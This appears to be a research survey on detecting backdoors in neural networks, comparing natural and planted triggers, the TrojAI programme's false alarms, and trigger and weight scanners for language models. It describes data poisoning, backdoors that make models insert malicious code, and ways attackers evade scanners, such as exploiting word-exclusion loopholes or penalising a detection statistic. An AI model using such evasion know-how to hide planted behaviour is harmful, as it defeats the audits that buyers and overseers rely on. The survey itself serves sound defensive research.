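Tao and colleagues use the word "natural" only for models whose training data wasn't poisoned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that even someone who has the training data can't always tell whether it was poisoned. Their task differs from scanning because they want to find poisoned examples in a data set before using it.

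In their simplest example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody has changed the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that this would count as a backdoor under most definitions. It arguably meets the four conditions of Tao and colleagues too, since a person would still label a photograph of a dog "dog" if a tennis ball lay beside it. Yet the classifier's answer isn't absurd, because ImageNet expects one label per photograph and the altered picture does contain a tennis ball.

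A second example used ImageNet pictures of cats with computer-generated hats pasted on and the label "cat" unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to classify a picture of something else as "cat" if it contained a hat. This was a deliberate attack, but every label was correct and a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph.

The argument behind these examples runs as follows:

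1. A backdoor attack works by putting examples into the training set in which some pattern goes with a chosen label.
2. Honest data also contains rare patterns that go with one label, and a network learns them in the same way.
3. An attacker may choose any pattern, including one that could occur in honest data or already does.
4. Nobody has a description of natural images that is precise enough to rule such patterns out.
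5. Therefore, the same data set could be either poisoned or honest, and a detector can't decide between the two without an assumption about the data or the attack.

The last step is hard to dispute. If an attacker's pictures of cats in hats are identical to pictures an honest photographer might have taken, a detector must give both sets the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

But two possible explanations need not be equally likely. Suppose 500 pictures of frogs and trucks contain the same yellow rectangle and are labeled "airplane". An honest mistake could have produced them, but a sensible reviewer would suspect an attack. The argument is strongest when the labels are correct and the pattern is ordinary, as with the hats. It shows that every detector needs assumptions, but it doesn't settle how good those assumptions can be.

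Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network. Others assume that the trigger has a certain size or shape, that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, or that the useful features in honest data appear in more examples than an attacker can poison. An attacker can learn from each assumption what to avoid, and the last one also conflicts with the fact that rare features matter for accuracy.

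### Looking for the strongest feature

Their replacement is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much the network's performance changes when one more example with that feature enters the training set. Let G(k) be the average margin on images with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. The margin is the score of the image's assigned label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength is

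s(k) = G(k + 1) − G(k).

For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve recognition of that breed, while one more picture containing sky changes little. For a trigger, G has to start low, because the trigger doesn't work without poisoning, and end high if the attack succeeds, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if a benign feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

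To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from the training examples that were included. Each example gets a weight, which estimates how much its presence helps. The strength of a feature is then roughly

the average weight of examples with the feature − the average weight of examples without it,

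averaged over the images that have the feature. Poisoned examples should strongly support one another, so the task becomes finding the group with the greatest mutual support. An exact search would take far too long. The researchers therefore started from random groups of ten different sizes, repeatedly swapped examples in and out to increase the support, and counted how often each example ended up in a final group. They removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, or 20% in one test, and trained a new network on the rest.

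The tests covered eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. The triggers worked on 16% to 99% of images before the removal and on 0.8% to 3.6% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did about as well against six of the attacks and reduced accuracy less. The other two attacks, both with correct labels, still worked on 10% and 26% of images after the older method was used, and these two cases are the best evidence for the new one.

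The assumption showed a weakness in a test where 5% of the training set was poisoned with one of the triggers. A random half of the set contained so many poisoned examples that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, although the trigger worked on 96% of images. Strength separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of only 61%, where 50% is chance. Training on random 30% samples raised the score to 99%. But the researchers found the problem by checking the strength of a trigger they already knew. A defender would have to try several sample sizes without knowing which result to believe.

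The assumption also can't be used to tell whether an attack took place. An unpoisoned data set has a strongest feature too, perhaps the antlers, and removing a fixed 10% of examples would delete the ones that support it. All eight tests used poisoned data, so they don't show how much this would harm an honest developer's model.

### From training data to a finished model

A model scanner has only the weights and a few clean images, so it can't use the method of Khaddaj and colleagues, which retrains 100,000 networks on samples of the original data. Their argument still applies to the scanner, because having only the finished network never makes detection easier. Someone with the training data can always train a network and scan that.

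Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turned this reasoning into a proof. They gave the detector a great advantage, namely the full training set and exact knowledge of how clean examples are distributed. They also required poisoned examples to come from a very different distribution, with an overlap of at most β. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible examples is a finite but very large X, an error rate of α requires a training set of roughly

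N ≥ √(β · X · ln(1/(2α))).

For CIFAR-10, an overlap of 0.1% and an error rate of 10% would require at least 10^3697 training images.

An artificial case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every possible arrangement of pixels is equally common in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a randomly chosen thousandth of them. Without information about which thousandth was chosen, a detector can distinguish the attacker's data from clean data only once images start to repeat, which practically never happens with so many possible images.

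Real photographs are very different from random arrangements of pixels, so this worst case may be very far from what a buyer encounters. Pichler and colleagues rule out a detector that works for all data and all attacks, including attacks designed to defeat it, but they stress that detection can still work in specific situations. The theorem also allows detection when β is zero, which means that no poisoned example could ever occur in clean data. This condition corresponds to a trigger made of foreign features, and the tennis ball and the hats don't meet it.

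The table lists what several methods take for granted and how an honest model or data set can violate it.

| Method | Assumption | How honest training can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reaching the target label takes a much smaller change than reaching any other | One class has a small, distinctive mark |
| ABS | One neuron can reveal the backdoor, and inputs can't activate most benign neurons strongly enough | A few pixels can imitate a feature such as antlers |
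| EX-RAY | A planted trigger changes features that don't normally separate the two classes | Two classes are so similar that almost any disturbance swaps them |
| Stored batch-normalisation statistics | The user's clean images resemble the honest training images | The training photographs carried a harmless logo |
| BAN | Disturbing a clean network's weights spreads its errors over many labels | One class is much more distinctive than the rest |
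| Strongest-feature method | No honest feature is stronger than the trigger | Unpoisoned data always has a strongest feature |

Researchers can find out how often clean models violate each assumption only by testing them. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models.

An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more than choose an ordinary-looking trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no one can distinguish models produced by the attacker's procedure from honestly trained ones, even with access to all the weights. A scanner could still find a weakness in such a model, but it couldn't tell from the weights whether someone had planted it.

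### Whether to report a natural backdoor

Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which need fixing whether or not anyone introduced them on purpose. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues take the same view of models that analyse compiled programs. An attacker can exploit defects in these models' data or training by inserting a small fixed pattern, such as an instruction. In the survey's two models of this kind, inserting five instructions gave a success rate above 80%.

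Anyone with the model and a few images can search for a natural trigger, while a planted one may be known only to the attacker who planted it. The transfer experiments suggest that an attacker might not need the model itself, only similar ones trained on the same public data. Natural triggers can also cause misclassifications by accident, for instance when a dog is photographed with a tennis ball.

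Tao and colleagues overstate the risk, though, when they call natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger and the target label, and often gets a success rate close to 100%. An attacker who relies on natural triggers is limited to those already in the model. The average universal patch worked on 88% of CIFAR-10 images, even for the best of several target labels.

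The same survey supports the case against reporting natural backdoors as tampering. If all 56 models have at least one, reporting every working trigger as sabotage would mean accusing all of their developers, and the warning would not help anyone choose between models. *EX-RAY* (Liu et al.) also argues against reporting natural backdoors as tampering.

These two positions are compatible, and some researchers hold both. Yingqi Liu, lead author of ABS and EX-RAY, also co-wrote the survey. A scanner can report which labels a trigger confuses, how large it is and how often it works, without classifying it as planted. A buyer could use those details to compare models even if they all have natural triggers.

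### Decisions that depend on the origin

An accusation against the developer depends entirely on origin, and a working trigger alone can't support one.

A backdoor's origin also matters when deciding whether to reject a model. Someone who planted one backdoor may have planted others that the scan missed, so the user has good reason to distrust everything from that source. Replacing a model because of a natural backdoor may achieve little if the new model learned from the same data, since many of the same triggers would probably work on it. The user would need a model with measurably weaker triggers, whoever supplied it.

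Knowing whether a backdoor was probably planted or natural helps in choosing a repair method. Pruning can remove many planted backdoors but did little against natural ones, which need hardening against each kind of trigger, and repairing them tends to reduce accuracy more. Sun and colleagues had better results with their own method, which reduced the success rates of the natural triggers they had found in three clean networks to less than 0.3%. These figures are only for the recovered triggers, so other patterns might still work, as with the Neural Cleanse repairs.

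Restrictions on use depend much less on a trigger's origin. They depend on which mistake the trigger causes and whether an attacker or chance could put it in front of the model. Sun and colleagues advise users to deal first with confusions they can't accept, such as a sign that forbids entry being read as one that allows it. A car that makes this mistake is unsafe whether the cause is an attacker's sticker or a feature the network learned from clean photographs. In a program that sorts holiday pictures, a few photos wrongly labelled as tennis balls are probably acceptable.

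## Clean models that detectors misjudged in the TrojAI programme

If natural triggers are as common as Tao and colleagues found, they should cause many of the detectors' false alarms. Checking this requires many models known to be clean and results from several detectors on each, and the TrojAI programme had both. In its final report, published in January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe which clean models the detectors misjudged and how easily natural triggers could be found, but they never directly tested whether the two were connected.

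### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research programmes for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme aimed to develop software that could find backdoors in AI systems before the systems were deployed. Contracted teams from universities and companies built the detectors, and a separate test group that included NIST trained the models.

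NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists four main rounds of image classifiers, then five of text models, followed by rounds of object detectors, malware classifiers and others. In each round, the testers published one set of models for the teams to learn from and kept another set hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on the hidden models without an internet connection. For each model, a detector had to give the probability of a backdoor. The testers made 19,264 models for these rounds, about half with backdoors.

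Most successful detectors either searched for triggers, as Neural Cleanse and ABS do, or used weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any input.

The testers knew that a clean model could resemble a backdoored one if it often misclassified a particular class or was easily fooled by small changes to an image, so they required high accuracy and trained many models to resist such changes. They also left more than 28,000 models out of the rounds because the models missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. TrojAI's clean models may therefore have fewer natural weaknesses than typical downloaded ones. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the programme.

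### Clean models that half the detectors got wrong

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the testing groups, took each team's best detector in a round and left out those that performed too poorly. They counted a probability above 50% as a warning. They called a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at most half of the detectors judged it correctly.

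| Round | Kind of model | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | Text | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Text | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7 | Text | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Text | 180 | 7 | 4% |
| 9 | Text | 216 | 22 | 10% |
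| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| 12 | PDF malware detection | 60 | 2 | 3% |

Altogether, the detectors misjudged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

The shares are hard to compare between rounds because they depend on how many detectors took part. In a separate analysis with its own quality threshold, only two teams qualified in round 4, but six did in round 11. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 10% of clean models, independently of the others. With two detectors, at least half will be wrong about 19% of clean models, because a single error is enough. With six, the share falls to 1.6%. Real detectors don't make independent errors, since they learn from the same published models, but the low figure for round 11 may partly reflect the larger number of teams.

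### What the misjudged models had in common

The researchers then looked for training settings that were unusually common among the misjudged models. They left out rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few misjudged models.

The researchers tested one setting at a time. For a numerical setting, they measured the distance between two groups of models as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of one group but only 20% of the other had a value of 4 or less, the gap at that point would be 60 percentage points. They drew 10,000 random groups of clean models, each as large as the misjudged group, and calculated the average distance between the misjudged group and the random ones. They did the same for each random group. They considered the setting significant if the misjudged group's average was higher than 95% of the random groups' averages.

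In round 4, the only setting that passed this test was the strength of adversarial training, meaning how far the training images were altered. The misjudged models had usually been trained at the highest strength. Round 5 showed a similar tendency, but several other settings also passed the test, including the source of the training data. Half of the misjudged text models had been trained on Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, one of 11 collections in use. Misjudged models also tended to share a data source in rounds 6 and 9.

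The evidence on adversarial training is fairly weak. Round 4 had only six misjudged models, and with a 95% threshold, about one setting in 20 will pass by chance. Reese and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. They also say the trends didn't appear in every round and that many correctly judged models had the same settings. In round 10, a broader analysis of 70 detectors found that the strength of adversarial training changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points, even though detectors misjudged 11% of that round's clean models.

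ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3, the first round with adversarial training, and this also seems to conflict with the finding. But the rounds differed in other ways too, whereas the new study compared models within a round. Adversarial training could reduce false alarms on average and still cause some at the highest strength.

### Why a misjudged model may have no natural backdoor

The researchers chose the candidate models because detectors misjudged them, and didn't search those models for triggers. A detector can misjudge a model for reasons unrelated to triggers.

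Models trained on the grocery reviews may have learned shortcuts that work like triggers, or the reviews may differ so much from the other collections that the detectors couldn't apply what they had learned elsewhere. Reese and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that choosing between them would require studying the data.

A detector's accuracy can also depend heavily on an ordinary design choice such as the model's architecture. In round 11, one team's detectors correctly judged 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of MobileNet v2 models, counting clean and backdoored models together. The reason a clean model was misjudged is even less certain when the detector uses weight analysis, because it may flag a model without any evidence that an input could exploit it.

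A correct verdict doesn't rule out a natural backdoor either. The detector may have missed the natural trigger, or found it and correctly dismissed it as natural.

### Two very different counts for round 2

In round 2, far fewer clean models were misjudged than may have had natural backdoors. Only two of the 72 clean test models count as misjudged, but about 29 would have had a natural backdoor if the rate were 40%, the upper figure Liu and colleagues gave for the round's clean training models. ABS alone, with its largest size limit, could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 training models.

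The testers made both sets of models for the same round, so the differences between them probably explain little of the gap. The choice of detectors matters more. The figure of 400 comes from one scanner with a very generous setting, while the figure of two comes from each team's best detector, after the teams had used the published models to learn which warnings to ignore. One of those teams combined ABS with EX-RAY, which removed most of the false alarms in this round.

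The requirement that at least half of the detectors be wrong reduces the count further. If three detectors each wrongly flag ten clean models, but never the same ones, they produce 30 false positives and no candidates. This may well have happened to some extent, since Liu and colleagues report that most teams in round 2 had many false positives and couldn't reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.80.

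The low count therefore means that good detectors seldom raised false alarms on the same clean model, not that natural backdoors were rare in round 2.

### Searching for patches on road signs

The second study looked for natural triggers directly. The testers used the 216 hidden models from round 11, which classify road signs in images of 256 by 256 pixels. Half of the models were clean, and the rest had planted triggers, which were either polygons on the signs or filters that changed the colours of the image.

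To make the comparison fair, the testers wanted patches that resembled the planted polygons. They had made the original images by placing a sign on a background, adding the polygon and then applying effects such as rain and fog. Some of these steps aren't differentiable, so the testers built a differentiable version of the process. They then optimised each patch to make a model consistently misclassify signs of one randomly chosen class across images. They made five attempts for each model and each type of patch.

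| Position | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 48 pixels | High success in nearly every attempt |
| Top right corner | 32 pixels | Slightly lower, with more variation between models |
| Top right corner | 16 pixels | Typically below 20%, but high for some models |
| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | High, with more variation than the largest corner patch |
| On the sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower and more varied |
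| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign | Better on average than the smallest corner patch |

The last type is closest to the planted polygons.

Reese and colleagues think that the largest corner patches act as the main sign in the picture, so the model classifies the patch and ignores the real sign. The success of these patches is less alarming than it looks because the model, as with the tennis ball, may be correctly recognising something that is there. The largest patches on the signs themselves cover at least half of the sign, so a person might not be able to identify it either.

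The testers also replaced the optimised patches with plain black, random noise or a picture of a sign that the model hadn't learned. Black and noise patches had no effect in the corner at any size. Black worked better than noise or the unfamiliar sign when placed on the sign itself, and even some small black patches caused errors. A black patch adds no feature of another class, so it presumably works by hiding part of the sign. But the optimised patches were always the most effective, so covering the sign explains only part of their success.

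### When the search finds the planted trigger

Clean and backdoored models gave broadly similar results, though average success was slightly lower on the backdoored ones. The main difference was that small and medium patches on the sign sometimes worked unusually well on backdoored models.

To find out why, the testers examined small sign patches that succeeded on more than 80% of images in backdoored models. In some cases, a planted trigger also caused the model to mislabel the class under attack. In those cases, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger, and most of these also looked like it, so the search had found the backdoor by accident. One patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted colour filter.

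When the testers then removed every patch that shared a victim or target label with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models looked alike for every size and position. A planted backdoor therefore seems to add a weakness without making the rest of the network easier or harder to fool.

An ordinary search often found the backdoor when it started from the right class, which is encouraging for scanners that search for triggers. But a scanner that starts from the wrong class may not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

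### How strong the natural patches were

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural patches are weaker than planted triggers. As evidence, they write that no small sign patch exceeded 80% if it had "the same source or target label as an intentional trigger". This contradicts their earlier finding, because the patches that recovered planted triggers had the same labels and were often highly successful. They probably meant patches that shared neither label.

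Even that version may be too strong. When the class under attack had no planted trigger, only 18% of the patches led to the target label of a planted trigger. If this figure, like the 73%, covers only patches with success rates above 80%, then the other 82% exceeded that limit without sharing either label with a planted trigger. The text is unclear on this, so 80% shouldn't be treated as a firm ceiling for natural patches.

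The limit applies only to small patches on the signs in one round and excludes the larger patches, many of which had high success rates. The testers also made only five attempts per model with each type of patch, using random victim classes, whereas an attacker could try every class and keep the best result. Tao and colleagues, who kept the best of several target labels, reported an average success rate above 80% for natural patches in CIFAR-10 models.

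The gap between natural and planted triggers also depends on the testers' choice to design planted triggers that work almost every time. Elsewhere in the report, Reese and colleagues point out that a less reliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who can try it repeatedly. If attackers accept such triggers, the success rate becomes a poorer guide to whether a trigger was planted.

### A score for natural vulnerabilities

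Patches are only one way to exploit a clean model. The third study proposed a broader measure based on how much the model's error rate changes when an incidental property of the image changes.

Reese and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to associate pitches with schools. It would then probably mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An enemy who knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch, without tampering with the model.

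Let M be 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it is correct. Let Y be the true class and Z an incidental property, such as cloud cover. The effect of changing Z from z′ to z for images of class y is

E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y].

The term do(Z = z) means setting the property to z and changing nothing else. The first part is the expected error rate after doing this, and the second is the expected error rate with the other value. If bases with a pitch had an error rate of 60% and otherwise identical bases without one had a rate of 20%, the effect of the pitch would be 40 percentage points.

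Photographs don't come in such matched pairs. The researchers therefore assumed that the incidental properties are independent of the class and of one another, which lets them compare existing images that have different values of Z. To allow for small samples, they divided the difference in error rates by its expected random variation:

S = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′)).

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and q is the error rate of both groups combined. Each group must contain at least five errors and five correct answers. A model's overall vulnerability score is the highest S across all properties, changes and classes.

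They tried this on a vision transformer trained with *Functional Map of the World*, a set of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories. The model was right 67% of the time. The properties were location, cloud cover, month and time of day. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock had a very different error rate from the rest, with a score of −14.3. The score for location was −15.5, because the model made fewer errors in a band of map zones from about 30 to 60 degrees east, which includes much of the Middle East.

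These differences are too large to be chance, even though the researchers tried many time windows and map zones and kept those with the highest scores. But a large score doesn't mean a large effect, because the score also grows with the number of images. Suppose the error rates are 40% and 30%. The score is about 1.5 with 100 images in each group and 14.8 with 10,000, even though the model is no easier to exploit.

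It is also doubtful that location itself causes the errors. Military facilities in the Middle East may look different from those elsewhere, for example because they stand in open desert. A comparison between regions would then also be a comparison between different kinds of base, which breaks the assumption that everything else stays the same. An attacker can't move a base to another continent to test the effect, though they may sometimes be able to choose when something is photographed.

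The score also counts every error, whichever wrong label the model gives, whereas most of the scanners discussed so far look for a change that sends many inputs to one particular label. A model could therefore have a high vulnerability score without containing anything that such a scanner would flag as a trigger.

The researchers planned to check whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with higher scores. They suggested training models with exaggerated associations, such as more pitches beside schools, to get a wide range of scores. They didn't run this test, so the link between the score and false alarms remains a hypothesis.

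### Did natural vulnerabilities affect the results?

The final report gives differing accounts of whether natural vulnerabilities affected the programme's results. After the patch study, the testers write that these vulnerabilities don't appear to have interfered with the programme's metrics. But the executive summary says that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one, and the concluding chapter says that they often led to false positives.

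The first answer is reasonable for round 11. The detectors misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, so natural weaknesses can't have caused many false alarms that several teams shared. This evidence comes from the count of misjudged models, not from the patches. The testers wanted to see whether clean models that were easier to attack with patches also received more false alarms, but they don't report that comparison. Round 11 was a poor choice for it because only one model was misjudged. The result is also little evidence about rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, where detectors misjudged between 10% and 14% of the clean models.

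The second answer fits the experience of the teams, who had to build filters to remove false alarms. But the report doesn't show how many of those alarms came from natural triggers. Reese and colleagues say elsewhere that the false alarms were often ordinary misclassifications.

The disagreement is partly about what the metrics were for. TrojAI labelled a model as backdoored only if the testers had planted a trigger, so a clean model with a natural weakness was still correctly labelled clean. A detector that flagged such a model because it found a powerful natural trigger lost points. That is fair if the aim is to detect tampering, but it penalises a warning that a buyer might find useful.

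The programme's data could show how often this happened. Researchers could run the same patch search on the misjudged image classifiers from rounds 1, 3 and 4 and on correctly judged clean models from the same rounds. If natural triggers caused the errors, the misjudged models should be noticeably easier to attack.

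## Language models in which ordinary words produce the suspicious output

A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should respond strongly to the word "awful". Adding it to a mildly favourable review may change the answer to negative, so a trigger search will find "awful" even in a clean model. Every working sentiment classifier responds to many such words, whereas only some image classes have features as distinctive as a deer's antlers.

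### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An image scanner can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the target label's score rises, but a prompt can only contain whole tokens. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it doesn't lead directly to a usable trigger. Trying every phrase is also impractical because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases.

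Trigger size is also a poor clue. Neural Cleanse relies on planted triggers being smaller than the changes needed to reach ordinary labels, but a single ordinary word such as "awful" can produce the suspicious output, and a planted trigger can hardly be shorter than that.

A scanner can test both labels of a sentiment classifier, but a chatbot can produce any text, so the scanner has no fixed list of outputs to search for. The backdoor's target may be a fixed sentence or a type of behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Legitimate instructions can also have the same effect as a trigger. For example, a model that correctly follows the instruction "Reply only with OK" gives the same answer to every question.

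### Excluding words that naturally lead to the target

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search for triggers in language models used as classifiers. They insert a candidate phrase z between a review and the question "Is this review positive or negative?" For a target label t, they calculate

M_t(z) = average of [p(true label) − p(t)]

over clean reviews with other labels, where p is the probability that the model gives a label. M is 1 if the model is certain of the true label and −1 if it is certain of the target. A planted trigger lowers M, but so does "magnificent" when the target is "positive".

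The researchers exclude such words in two ways. First, they classify single tokens with the original model, before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), and drop any token that it rates more than 80% likely to be positive or more than 65% likely to be negative. This removes 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens, each group about a tenth of the vocabulary.

The second method catches words that the first one misses. K_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between the internal activations for the candidate and those for genuine reviews with the target label. It is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The search minimises

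L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · K_t(z).

Suppose "magnificent" has an M of −0.9 and a K of 0.80, while "seriously" has an M of −0.8 and a K of 0.74. With λ set to 40, as in the main experiments, "magnificent" scores 31.1 and "seriously" 28.8. Lower scores rank higher, so "seriously" ranks above "magnificent" even though it is slightly less effective at changing the label. At this setting, a difference in similarity of more than 0.05 outweighs any possible difference in M. Li and colleagues report that the trigger's tokens stayed among the top 20 candidates over a wide range of λ.

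The search keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with every other allowed token in both orders, and keeps the 20 best pairs. It then does the same for three-token phrases. This requires at most about five million tests instead of 27 trillion.

To decide whether a label is a backdoor target, the researchers take its five best phrases. They measure how many clean reviews these phrases send to that label and how confident the model is in its wrong answers. They suspect a backdoor if both figures are unusually high compared with the other label's.

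### Results on ten small models

Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a Google language model, fine-tuned on film reviews. Five were clean, and the other five had learned to answer "positive" when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously." The trigger worked on at least 98% of negative reviews.

"Seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five backdoored models, and the full trigger phrase, "Tell me seriously", was among the three best phrases in two of them. But naturally positive words also ranked high, including "relief", "thankfully" and the Romanian words for "healthy" and "trust". The foreign words disappeared from the best pairs, but "treat" and "blast" did not. In one model, "Overall some treat" ranked above the trigger phrase. Someone who didn't know the trigger could not have picked it out from the ranking alone.

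The two detection measures separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. The published plot shows 20 points, one for each label of each model. Each label is compared with the other, so a model's two points are mirror images and the plot contains ten measurements. Li and colleagues don't give a cut-off fixed in advance.

### When a trigger has an ordinary meaning

The method assumes that a real trigger's tokens are not strongly associated with the target in ordinary use. Li and colleagues argue that attackers would avoid a word like "magnificent" because it is easy to detect, and that a model isn't really wrong to respond positively to it.

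The second argument is debatable. Most people would still call a page of complaints negative if it ended with "magnificent". A classifier that labels such a page positive has the kind of weakness that Tao and colleagues count as a natural backdoor.

The first argument fails if attackers know that scanners exclude positive words. *CSO-LLM* has the same loophole. Even if poisoning raised a word's success rate on negative reviews from 60% to 100%, the scanner would discard the word before testing it.

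Excluding words can also remove a neutral trigger. If the original model was already poisoned, it might score "seriously" as strongly positive, and the word would then be excluded. The similarity penalty could also hide a trigger, because the scanner measures similarity inside the suspect model, which may have learned to represent the trigger similarly to the target label. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar shift in chat models, where adding a trigger to a harmful request made the request's internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. The penalty didn't hide the trigger in the tests by Li and colleagues, which used an early layer.

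Common words that aren't associated with the target output can also be triggers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that insert malicious code when an instruction contains "please", "given" or "function". "Given" occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions used for training. A scanner that excludes words associated with the target would still test these triggers, but one that checks only rare words would miss them.

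### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's weight comparison gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model fine-tuned from the same base. Let x_k be the input that the matrix receives for token k in the base model. The token's score at one layer is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_k‖

over the matrices that receive the layer's input. A high score means that this layer responds to the token very differently in the two models.

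Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each token separately:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of clean models. A token that scores high in all of them no longer stands out.

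The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even if it was wrong. The training data also contained similar phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", with honest answers. The highest-ranked word was part of the trigger in all eight backdoored SmolLM2-360M models and all six GPT-2-medium models. The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar reports those results separately because the models had learned the ordinary task poorly.

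Khilar tests for a backdoor without naming the trigger by comparing a model's highest z with the highest value among held-out clean models. The two clean models flagged because of their low learning rate exceeded this threshold by only 5% and 6%. Their weights had changed less, so subtracting the reference model's larger changes probably left a difference unlike those between ordinary clean models. Rescaling each model's changes before the subtraction corrects for this.

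The threshold for Qwen is based on a single held-out clean model. Another clean model from the same population would have an even chance of scoring higher and causing a false alarm. The weakest Qwen backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, so raising the threshold much to prevent false alarms could make the scanner miss real backdoors.

The score also measures a trace left by training more than the backdoor itself. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, retraining some layers on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. The trace is still evidence of tampering in that case. An attacker who knows the method can make the trace unreadable. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the statistic, and the method failed on all of them, while the triggers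 still worked every time.

### Comparing the change with what the buyer requested

A company might legitimately train a model to respond to a codeword, for example by switching to French. Khilar's statistic could flag that word too, because it measures a change in the response to a token, whatever the purpose of that change.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script lists the tokens that the weight changes affect most, and a separate language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads this list along with a description of what the buyer requested. The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model write code that sent its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

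The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description allowed the change of address, the reviewer flagged only one of the same 47, so the verdict depended on what the buyer had authorised. The reviewer flagged none of 16 models with harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable when a trigger phrase appeared.

Bulut tried to test whether innocent words cause false alarms. Two groups of 320 clean models learned from answers that contained ".invalid" addresses only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged two models in one group and three in the other. But only 2 of the 736 lists for such models contained any form of "invalid", so the test doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell an innocent word from a backdoor when the word is on the list. The base model could already write these addresses on request, so it probably had nothing new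 to learn.

None of the 12 false alarms in the three clean groups involved "invalid". In most cases, the reviewer mistook an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", for a replacement for part of an address. A simple script that looked for new words in addresses flagged eight of the 12 models, which suggests that the lists themselves were misleading.

The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which change a model through small added matrices. The same reviewer found 41 of the 48 when given a comparison of the models' outputs instead.

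### Finding triggers that a model has memorised

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that finds candidate triggers in the model's own output. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so the scanner collects recurring strings and tests whether they change the model's behaviour.

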